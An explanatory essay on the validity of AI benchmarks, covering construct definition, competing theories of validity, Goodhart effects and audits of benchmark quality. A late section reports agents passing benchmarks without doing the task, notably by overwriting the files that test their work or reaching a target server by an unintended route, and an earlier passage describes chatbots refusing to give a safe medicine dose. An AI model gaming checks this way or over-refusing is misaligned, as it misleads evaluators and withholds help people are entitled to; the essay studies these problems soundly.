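The decomposition doesn't determine which factors are decisive, and Truong and colleagues don't claim that it does. A paid subscription, for example, can exclude poorer users even if it looks like a fair reason for better service, and in many settings income is arbitrary. They suggest weakening correlations like the one between subscription and income, or setting a justifiable threshold for when a factor counts as decisive, which leaves the hard judgement to the evaluator. They also report no experiment showing that metrics designed this way perform better, though their point about occupation doesn't need one because it follows from how the metric works.

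### Objections

Wallach and colleagues answer the objection that defining the concept first is slow by saying that teams which already think about their assumptions will find it fairly light work. They add that teams don't have to consult social scientists, though it's probably wise when the stakes are high. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for people who use model judges, lets them take a definition from existing literature as long as they settle it before choosing indicators. However, Chouldechova and colleagues concede that their framework covers what evaluators should do but not how to do it.

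There is some evidence that specifying a test in detail improves its prompts. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, worked with social workers in American schools who use chatbots to prepare questions for teachers. The researchers drew up a form with eight fields, covering who uses the system, what the test should measure and what each test prompt must contain. A language model then wrote 100 test prompts from the completed form and three sample prompts. For comparison, it wrote another 100 from the samples and a two-sentence description. Five of six social workers preferred the prompts based on the form. These also covered more of the possible combinations of people, observations and interpretations, scoring 0.23 against 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The description of the intended users did the most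 to make the situations realistic, and it was one of the shortest fields to fill in.

The coverage result is weaker than it looks, because the combinations came from the form and only one set of prompts drew on it. The social workers' preference is better evidence, though it comes from only six people reading a handful of prompts. More importantly for the question of speed, one of the researchers had already worked out with the organisation what makes a good question. The experiment suggests that a definition is quick to use once somebody has it, but producing the first one may still be slow.

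A more serious objection is that people will never agree on what a word like "fairness" means. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, software used in the American justice system to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than it did white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

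Both claims can be true at once. For example, software might assess two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 200 in the second. In each group, it flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of those who do not reoffend. In the second it flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10%. When reoffending rates differ, no imperfect system can equalise both the meaning of a rating and the rates of error. Choosing which to equalise is a value judgement that better data cannot settle.

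The framework allows for this, because it requires people to state a definition but not to share the same one. Looking back on the article years later, Adcock still holds that researchers should justify a definition by their goals and context rather than call it right. Others with different goals can reasonably choose a different definition. For COMPAS, this would mean publishing two measures under two names and arguing openly about which one a court should care about.

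Adcock also reports Frederic Schaffer's criticism that researchers favour the meanings that matter to them and overlook those that matter to the people they study. Adcock rejects parts of Schaffer's account, but now says that the standard was never suited to interpretive research, which studies how people understand their own actions and doesn't usually try to measure anything. AI evaluators do measure things, so the criticism still applies to them. Wallach and colleagues propose including affected people in the debate over the definition, which they can follow more easily than annotation rules or code. The school study shows why this helps. The social workers often explained a child's behaviour by the child's "brainstate", an idea from their training that the prompts written without the form never mentioned. Somebody must still decide whom to consult and whose view prevails.

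Behaviour that looks directly observable often still needs a definition. The last objection, that defining such behaviour adds little, is nearly true for seconds per reply but not for copying from training data. Wallach and colleagues point out that before a computer can check whether a chatbot has copied a passage, someone must decide whether 30 matching tokens (the word fragments that language models process) are enough or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts. They must also decide whether to include copying that occurs only under a deliberate attack. These choices can affect disputes over copyright and privacy.

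The objection is strongest when the test uses the actual work. If a company wants to know how many of its invoices an assistant files correctly, it can check a random sample, and it has little to define beyond "correctly". If it then advertises the result as a measure of "financial reasoning", it also needs to define that term.

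## Validity: what the word means and what counts as evidence

After evaluators define what they want to measure, they still have to show that the scores measure it. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to show this. They disagree even about whether validity belongs to the test itself, an interpretation of its scores, or a decision based on them. For AI, the answer affects what benchmark makers have to prove and whether a buyer's misuse of the benchmark counts against them.

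### Four accounts of validity

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before a test is published. For some tests this is simple. An employer can correlate aptitude scores with later job performance, and a teacher can check that a spelling test fairly samples the words on the syllabus. But anxiety and intelligence have no agreed measure to compare a test with and no fixed list of contents to sample, so *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed checking such tests against a theory.

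A nomological network is a theory made up of laws that link a construct to other constructs and to things anyone can observe. In Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety would explain this pattern, but ambition would not.

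On this account, the makers of a reasoning benchmark would have to state which other tests its scores should and shouldn't correlate with, then test those predictions. A failed prediction would show that something was wrong, but the fault could lie in the benchmark, the other test or the theory. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

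Samuel Messick (1989, 1995) combined the different types of validity into a single judgement about how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. The American professional standards for testing now define validity in much the same way, as Shepard notes in *Evaluating test validity* (2016). In *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for people who test doctors and nurses, Cook and Hatala (2016) list Messick's five sources of evidence: the test's content, its internal structure, its relationships with other variables, its consequences, and response process. Response process covers how test-takers arrive at their answers and how faithfully the record reflects what they did. For example, there is a response-process problem if a model looks up the answer key online during a test.

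For Messick, no benchmark is valid in general. A score that is good evidence for choosing between two research prototypes may be poor evidence for choosing a medical assistant, so each use needs its own justification. Cook and Hatala complain that his framework lists five sources of evidence but gives evaluators little idea which to collect first.

In 1992, Michael Kane proposed treating validation as an argument, and he restated the approach in 2013. Evaluators write down the assumptions needed to get from a test performance to a decision based on it, then test the most doubtful ones. Cook and Hatala compare evaluators to a lawyer preparing a case, with the test's users as the jury. A benchmark's makers would therefore publish their assumptions along with the scores. *The interpretation-use argument*, which recommends Kane's approach for medical education, acknowledges the criticism that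 the approach is too flexible to be practical. That flexibility also lets makers pick assumptions that are easy to confirm.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reject this whole development in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In *Validity and Truth*, they say more plainly that a test is valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute. On this view, evidence helps people find out whether a test is valid but doesn't make it valid.

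Test scores can correlate with an ability that plays no part in producing them. Larger models tend to know more facts and to reason better, so across 50 models of different sizes, scores on a trivia quiz might correlate strongly with reasoning ability even if answering the quiz required no reasoning. Someone who looked only at correlations could mistake the quiz for a test of reasoning. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they train one copy of a model on proofs and another on trivia, then see which copy's quiz score rises.

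Cronbach and Meehl would also have wanted that experiment, since they considered deliberate intervention more powerful than retesting people. The accounts disagree more about what the research establishes than about what research to do. Benchmark makers can accept the account by Borsboom and colleagues, which states most clearly what they hope is true of their benchmark, and still use Kane's approach to look for places where it might be false.

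### Seven kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach draw on several of these traditions to identify seven aspects of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) later applied the same seven to language models used as judges.

*Face validity* is whether the measurements look plausible. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A reasoning benchmark that ranked a chatbot from 2020 above the best current model would be suspect for the same reason. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares face validity to a statistical test that can reject a hypothesis but never confirm it. Cook and Hatala would drop the term, because judging a test by its appearance is like judging a car's speed by its colour.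 It is safer to ask whether the results are plausible than whether the test is, because a good test can look wrong. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness, but its readings turned out to be more regular than human touch.

*Content validity* is whether a test covers every relevant part of the construct and nothing else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names the two ways a test can fail. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test misses part of the construct, as when a mathematics benchmark accepts only numerical answers and so leaves out proofs. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something else affects the score, as when fluent or long-winded writing raises a score meant to reflect skill. The test must also combine the parts in a way that matches the construct. If medical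 advice is safe only when both the diagnosis and the urgency are right, a test that marks each separately and adds the marks would give half marks to a chatbot that always gets the diagnosis right and the urgency wrong, even though its advice is never safe.

A test has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate with validated measures of the same construct. For example, two benchmarks that measure how often models invent facts should rank models similarly. Agreement is weak evidence if both benchmarks use the same faulty model judge. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about tools that predict reoffending, which may agree because they all treat arrests as crimes. When two measures disagree, the older one may be at fault. Psychologists first trusted Binet's intelligence scale because it tended to agree with schoolteachers. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl could write that if three teachers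 called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement.

*Discriminant validity* requires that scores not follow things the test isn't meant to measure. A helpfulness score that rises with the length of the answer, whatever the answer contains, would fail. Some correlation is acceptable if the two properties really are related, and helpful answers may well need more words. Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough limits on the damage. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, and at 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for creativity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so the share of the test's reliable variance that comes from creativity lies roughly in the range

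$$0.60^2 = 0.36 \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; 1 - 0.40^2 = 0.84$$

The lower limit is tentative because the test and the laboratory task might both measure something besides creativity. Even so, reporting a range of 36% to 84% is more honest than calling the test "validated", and developers of a helpfulness benchmark could calculate a similar range.

*Predictive validity* is whether scores predict related outcomes that the measure doesn't already include. For a coding benchmark, one such outcome might be how often software maintainers accept a model's changes. Predicting the score on more questions from the same benchmark doesn't count. The health-care software that used costs to represent needs failed this test because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

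*Hypothesis validity* is whether the scores match what people already have good reason to believe about the construct. If a benchmark measures reasoning over many steps, models should generally do worse on it when they have to answer without any working. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale of attitudes to the church, on which churchgoers ought to score differently from other people. Cronbach and Meehl would also distrust a scale that separated the two groups perfectly, because some people who don't attend church still like it. Hypothesis validity is not clearly distinct from predictive validity, and some researchers merge the two.

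*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the scores. Suppose a benchmark rewards chatbots for refusing dangerous requests, and developers respond by building chatbots that won't tell a parent the safe dose of a child's medicine. Jacobs and Wallach would count that as evidence about the benchmark's validity, but others would not.

### From "90 against 80" to "A reasons better"

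Suppose models A and B take the same 100-question mathematics test. A gets 90 right and B gets 80, and A's developer announces that A is better at mathematical reasoning. Kane's approach divides the reasoning from the models' answers to a decision to buy one into four inferences, each of which depends on a premise that could be false.

The **scoring** premise is that each mark records whether the answer was right. Evidence for it would include an audit of the answer key, a second marker's scores for a sample of answers, and proof that both models worked under the same conditions. The premise fails if, for example, the marking software accepts only decimals and B writes 12 of its correct answers as fractions. B's real score would then be 92, and the claim would rank the two models in the wrong order.

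**Generalisation.** Here the premise is that the 100 questions stand for all questions of that kind. The evidence is how the makers chose the questions, how many there are, and how consistent the results are. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. A gap of 10 points is then compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true difference of anything from almost nothing to about 20. More questions would narrow the range, but they wouldn't help if A had met some of them in training. If A had seen 50 of the questions and got all of those right, it must have got 40 of the other 50. That is 80%, the same as B's overall score.

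**Extrapolation** is the step from questions on a test to mathematical reasoning anywhere else. It needs evidence that the scores correlate with less exam-like measures of reasoning and not too closely with measures of recall. Someone should also read the mistakes. Cronbach and Meehl note that if students often misread the questions on a mathematics test, a low score is no longer clear evidence of weak mathematics. If 15 of B's 20 errors come from misread diagrams, most of the gap is due to vision. The inference can also fail when the marking is accurate. An engineer may need a model to notice that a problem has no solution, and a test with only solvable problems doesn't measure that.

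**Decision.** Even if A reasons better, the buyer must still assume that this justifies choosing it. The relevant evidence is about costs, errors and what happens to the people affected. A school looking for a tutor might do better with B if B is better at explaining pupils' mistakes. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, a study of a checklist for setting up a surgical robot, works through the same four inferences. It concludes that the evidence supports using the checklist to give trainees feedback, but not yet to accredit them.

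A buyer who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, sure that all four are true. Because all four must hold, strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another. A thousand extra questions would not fix the problem with the fractions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies this reasoning to the law. It proposes a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each important claim about a system, and warns against averaging everything into a single risk score that could hide a serious weakness.

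### Narrow claims and broad ones

If A's developer had claimed only that A answers this kind of question more accurately, the third inference would have been unnecessary. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) builds its approach to AI evaluation around this choice of what to claim. It quotes Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, is reasonable evidence that a system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence of human-expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

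Salaudeen and colleagues begin with what the claim is about. This may be a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook questions, or a construct, such as reasoning. Evaluators then ask whether the test measured that same thing and, if not, whether the result supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct. The wider the gap between what they measured and what they claim, the more kinds of evidence they need. Salaudeen and colleagues use five: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity. Criterion validity is whether the score predicts the thing of interest or agrees with an established standard for it, and external validity is whether the result holds in other settings.

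They apply this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and consider only the evidence in the paper that introduced it.

| Claim from a high GPQA score | What it needs | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The system answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences | content and external validity | experts wrote the questions, but some topics may be missing and nobody had compared other question formats |
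| It answers scientific questions in general | criterion validity as well | human experts' accuracy offers a standard, but there was no test of whether scores predict results on other exams |
| It has general reasoning ability | all five kinds | no correlation with other tests of reasoning, and no clear way to separate reasoning from knowledge or memory |

The same score therefore supports the first claim fairly well and the last one hardly at all. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), by four of the researchers, simplifies the method for policymakers into asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. For example, accurate arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent.

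Salaudeen and colleagues start from an existing benchmark and ask what claims it can support, whereas Wallach and colleagues start from a concept and design a test for it. Starting from the benchmark is more practical, because buyers seldom get to commission a test. It also allows for a score that predicts something useful even though nobody knows what it measures. The narrowest claims, such as "this model does well on GPQA", are easy to defend but of little use to most people, who need a model for other tasks. The risk is that people narrow a claim until it is safe and then advertise the broad version anyway.

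Some important claims can't be narrowed. For example, the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and risk is a construct. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) used Salaudeen and colleagues' method to judge evaluations in this area. It had to leave out criterion validity because no gold-standard measure exists for the properties being evaluated. It also left out consequential validity because it was judging claims, not how people use the results.

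### When a score becomes a target

Gaming is often discussed as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case in American schools, where districts used changes in pupils' test scores to decide which teachers to keep. Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. Salaudeen and colleagues expect something similar if AI companies use benchmarks to guide training that don't measure the abilities the companies care about.

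A simple model shows how this happens. Let a model's score x be the sum of its ability a and a second quantity g, which stands for everything that helps on this test and nowhere else, such as familiarity with the format or leaked answers:

$$x = a + g$$

If a and g vary independently, the share of the differences between models' scores that comes from ability is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

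where each σ is a standard deviation. Before anyone cares about the test, g may hardly differ from one model to the next. With standard deviations of 10 points for ability and 3 for g, ability accounts for 100/109, or 92%, of the variance. Once the score affects sales, developers have a reason to raise whichever quantity is cheaper to raise, and some will go further than others. If the standard deviation of g grows to 10, ability's share falls to 50%.

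This can happen without anyone cheating. If a developer trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that version will tend to have a high g as well as a high a.

A rising score on a popular benchmark may, however, reflect real improvement rather than gaming. Cronbach and Meehl discuss pupils coached for an intelligence test. If the coaching also improves their intellectual work at school, their scores should rise, but if it improves only their test-taking, the test is a poor measure of intellect. AI developers can run the same check by testing a model on new questions. Suppose extra training raises a model's score from 80 to 90 on a mathematics benchmark, but only from 80 to 82 on new questions of equal difficulty. About eight of the ten points gained are then specific to the benchmark. New questions in the same format can't show whether the model has only learned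 to handle that format, so the check should also include a different kind of task.

### Are harmful consequences a defect of validity?

The PSA blood test gives reliable results that are strongly associated with prostate cancer. Cook and Hatala explain that experts no longer widely recommend it for screening because PSA levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies and anxiety, and because treating the cancers it does find often fails to improve men's health. The test is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment. One could say that the PSA test is invalid for screening, or that it is a valid measure with a bad use.

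Jacobs and Wallach, following Messick, take the first view. They argue that measurements shape how people understand the thing they measure, so the consequences can't be separated from the meaning. If schools treat test gains as good teaching for long enough, test gains become what "good teaching" means there. Harm is also often the first sign of a bad measurement. The same value-added system consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and pupils still learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflected social inequality than that better teachers avoided those schools.

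Borsboom and colleagues give a causal account of validity, in which a test measures an attribute if differences in the attribute produce the differences in scores. On this account, the consequences of using the scores can't affect validity. Kane's view falls between the two positions. Harmful consequences can make a use of the scores unacceptable, but rejecting the use does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation behind it, and a valid interpretation is not enough to justify the use.

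A benchmark can do harm whether or not it measures accurately. For example, a toxicity benchmark for chatbots might penalise ordinary sentences in a minority dialect, and companies that relied on it would end up silencing the people who speak that way. Another benchmark might accurately measure how well models find security holes in software, and criminals might use it to choose a model. The first does harm because it measures badly, so a better toxicity measure would remove most of the harm. Making the security benchmark more accurate would only help the criminals choose a more capable model.

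Kane's separation of interpretation from use works best in practice, provided that evaluators report on both. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* divides the work of gathering evidence in a similar way. A system's provider supplies evidence of its abilities and known limits, while the organisation that deploys it has to justify using it in that setting and making decisions that way. A third party then checks whether the evidence supports the use.

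### Do constructs made for people fit models?

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a "postulated attribute of people". Many of the tests used in AI evaluation, and much of its vocabulary, including reasoning, knowledge and personality, come from the study of people. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* warns that validity evidence does not "travel" from one group to another, even within medicine. An exam that shows whether medical students have learned enough to pass a paediatrics course can't, without further evidence, show whether junior paediatricians are ready to practise alone. A language model differs from a medical student much more than a junior doctor does, so a test validated on people also needs further evidence before it is used to judge a model.

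Human tests can be short because human abilities occur together in familiar patterns. An examiner who sees a student solve a hard integral doesn't need to check that the student can count. These patterns are part of the nomological network for people, and Salaudeen and colleagues stress that no one has worked out an equivalent for AI. They illustrate such a network with a diagram of human intelligence based on the Wechsler scale, but caution that it may not apply to machines. Without a network for AI, an evaluator who finds that a system reasons well about physics may wrongly assume that it reasons equally well about psychology.

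The causal account also raises doubt about whether the attribute exists in the model at all. Psychologists test working memory by asking people to repeat a list of digits backwards, because limits on working memory make longer lists harder. A language model has the whole list in its input while it writes the answer, so it could get full marks without anything resembling human working memory. The high score would still reflect something about the model, but it would be wrong to call it working memory.

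Researchers can still use human tests on models. If a company only wants to know whether exam scores predict how accurately a model answers its customers' tax questions, it can check the prediction directly, without deciding whether the model "understands" tax. Claims about understanding or reasoning need a network built from evidence about models. That evidence is harder to collect than evidence about people, even though models don't get tired during testing. Researchers can recruit a thousand people who grew up in different homes and went to different schools, but fifty language models may share much of their training text, and some may be modified copies of others. A correlation across all fifty could therefore rest on only a few independent cases.

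## What reviews and statistical tests say about the validity of AI benchmarks

Benchmark makers can find plenty of advice on what evidence of validity to collect, and several teams have checked how much of that evidence exists. Some read the papers that introduce benchmarks, while others analysed scores or tried to pass a benchmark without doing its tasks.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The researchers began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then read the titles and abstracts and narrowed them to 522. Finally, 29 experts checked those by hand and kept the articles that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed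 an old one.

One expert per article answered a long list of questions about the phenomenon (the review's word for a construct), the task, the metric and the claims. For GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key.

| What the experts found | Share of benchmarks |
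|---|---|
| A definition of the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Items chosen at least partly for convenience | 39.3% |
| Items chosen at least partly at random | 17.1% |
| Any uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 16.0% |
| Any evidence or argument for validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Comparison with human performance | 32.4% |

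About a fifth of the articles never defined what they measured. The review counts 47.8% of the definitions in the rest as contested, as with "harmlessness", which people define differently. That figure may be too low, because its appendix lists more contested phenomena (225) than agreed ones (203).

Choosing items for convenience means taking whatever questions are easy to get. The makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks used only this method, and the makers of another 27.0% combined it with others. The review's recommendations mention only the 27.0%, which understates how common the practice is. The practice matters because ready-made questions have features that nobody chose for the new purpose. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them doesn't predict how well it will handle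 larger numbers.

The review records what makers wrote in their articles, and a benchmark can measure something well even if its makers never argued that it does. The review therefore doesn't support Branford and Kraft's conclusion that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless" and oversold. The experts also checked whether each article's claims stayed within its own definition, and answered "yes" 435 times and "no" 18 times. If people oversell these benchmarks, they mostly do it outside the original articles, for instance when a company announces a new model.

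Some of the review's percentages also rest on unreliable coding. Two experts independently coded a random sample of 46 articles. They agreed 95% of the time on whether a task was a plausible measure of the phenomenon, but only 54% of the time on whether the article defined the phenomenon at all. Two people who each said "yes" at random 78% of the time would have agreed about 66% of the time. Agreement was also poor on how makers chose their items and on whether a definition was contested. Bean and colleagues don't report agreement for the question that produced the 16% figure on statistics.

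They also acknowledge that the language model may have excluded relevant articles (in a check of 50, it wrongly excluded one of the nine that belonged). They add that conference proceedings leave out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which have been among the most influential.

### The eight-part checklist

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark makers:

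- Define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately if it has several.
- Measure nothing else. If a benchmark demands answers in a strict format, test separately whether models can produce that format.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
- Explain what comes from older datasets and what was wrong with them.
- Prepare for models that have already seen the questions, for example by keeping some questions secret.
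- Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors, and check whether they come from a lack of the ability in question.
- Argue for the benchmark's validity, including its weaknesses.

Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K, which does well on the first point because the GSM8K paper describes the kind of problems it contains and what they are useful for. The paper also recognizes that arithmetic slips could lower a score meant to reflect reasoning, so its own model used a calculator. Bean and colleagues would go further and let every model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5, which the scoring software then works out. The GSM8K paper includes no error analysis, and later researchers found that models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on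 grade-school problems, but they are less sure about using it as evidence of logical reasoning.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmarking and finds some problems that a checklist for makers can't fix, including misaligned incentives and a competitive culture that puts record scores ahead of wider social concerns. It also criticises the habit of testing a text-based model once, when many systems now handle images and sound and work with people and other software.

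### Do scores behave as their labels predict?

Convergent and discriminant validity mean that tests of the same ability agree more than tests of different abilities. Checking for them takes a large collection of scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the reviewers, used results for 4,395 models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The scores covered 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark with tasks such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

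The analysis starts from a latent factor model, which psychologists use to look for a few abilities behind many test scores:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x is the list of one model's 19 scores, f is its unobserved abilities, and e is the error specific to each subtask. The numbers in L, called loadings, show how strongly each subtask is linked to each ability. Two subtasks that measure the same ability should both have high loadings on it, and a subtask that measures something else should have a lower one.

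Size complicates this, because it can make even unrelated tests correlate. In these data the average correlation between two subtasks was 0.64, so nearly any pair looks as if it measures the same thing. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac had found a single "Artificial General Ability" behind 65.6% of the variance in leaderboard scores. Kearns suspected that it was mostly size under another name, and so made size part of the model:

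$$f = w \log n + u$$

Here, n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), w is how much each ability grows with size, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. The thesis calls the result the structured capabilities model.

It also stretches the scale of the scores. If b is a score and c is what guessing would earn, the new score is, apart from scaling constants,

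$$\log\frac{b - c}{1 - b}$$

On a true-or-false task, where c is 0.5, a score of 75% becomes 0, 95% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 3.9. Going from 95% to 99% therefore raises the transformed score almost as much as going from 75% to 95%, which is sensible if the last few questions are the hardest.

Without stretching the scale or adding size, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks had in common. With both changes, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Stretching the scale alone gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split is not good evidence that the general ability was an illusion created by size. Adding size improved two statistics that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but made the overall fit slightly worse.

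The thesis also tests how well models' estimated abilities predict their scores on a hidden subtask. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden subtask to work out how those abilities related to it, and tested the predictions on the highest 20%. Kearns compared this procedure with two simpler methods, one that uses only model size and one that summarises the scores without allowing for errors peculiar to each subtask.

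| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Summary of scores, no allowance for error | 1.47 |
| Size only | 3.56 |

The new model beat the second method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap between their averages comes from one subtask, working out when events happened. The comparison with size is more convincing. Size alone did worse on all 19 subtasks, so other scores clearly contain information about a model that its size doesn't.

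Kearns describes the resulting abilities as valid measures of constructs, as far as one benchmark can establish that. This claim is too strong, because Kearns interpreted the abilities after seeing which subtasks clustered together. To test convergent and discriminant validity properly, researchers would predict the clusters first, which Kearns recommends as the next step. The sample also includes many models that are near-copies of others. Ilić and Gignac removed such models from their own sample, which cut it from 3,862 to 591, but Kearns kept every model with complete results.

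Examining one benchmark closely can sometimes reveal more about discriminant validity than analyzing thousands of scores. *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on research at Stanford University, describes a problem with BBQ, a test of social bias. Its multiple-choice questions deliberately leave out information, so that the right answer is "unknown". A prejudiced model that is good at spotting trick questions will therefore look fair, while an unprejudiced model that misses the trick will look biased. The Stanford researchers conclude that BBQ comes closer to measuring reading comprehension than social bias.

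Older data also support this, though weakly. Kearns reports that Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of only 29 models and found that BBQ grouped with mathematics benchmarks under a factor they called "Reasoning". We would expect this grouping if BBQ rewards careful reading.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method released in September 2026, applies this kind of analysis to individual questions to find out which capabilities each benchmark actually measures. This could also help benchmark makers drop questions that measure the wrong thing.

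### Passing the test without doing the task

Agents are harder to score than models that answer questions, because the scorer has to work out whether the agent's changes to files, websites or databases completed the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks for task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the scorer passes an agent if and only if the agent completed the task.

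Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in their scoring. All ten had gaps in reporting, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. The team ran experiments to find out how much the flaws mattered.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent passes impossible requests by changing nothing | A do-nothing agent passes 38% |
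| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena | Lax matching of answers, and an unchecked model judge | Performance overstated by 1.4–5.2% |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

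τ-bench tests customer service, and its airline tasks include requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The scorer compares the booking database before and after. An agent that understands the fare rules leaves it alone, but so does an agent that returns an empty reply. The empty replies earned 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model in its day, earned 35%. Anyone who saw only the two scores would choose the agent that does nothing.

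The OSWorld result shows that benchmark flaws can also make agents look worse than they are. Its tasks were sound when written, but the scoring depended on the layout of live websites.

Zhu and colleagues turned what they learned into a checklist and used it to repair CVE-Bench, which measures how well agents attack websites with known security holes. One attack makes a database pause so that the attacker can infer its contents from the delay. CVE-Bench gave credit whenever the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database log, even if it hadn't run. This flaw alone inflated success rates by 32.5 points. In trial runs, agents also succeeded suspiciously often at another kind of attack, because they had found a way to reach the target server directly. Closing that route cut success rates by 10 points.

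Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, which can make their results misleading even when the tasks and scoring are sound. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on τ-bench's retail tasks, in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Agents also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations were less accurate at predicting how agents would do with the former group.

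A collection of sound benchmarks may also leave out what matters most. Caban describes an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to invent facts and 31.2% how dependably models perform. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

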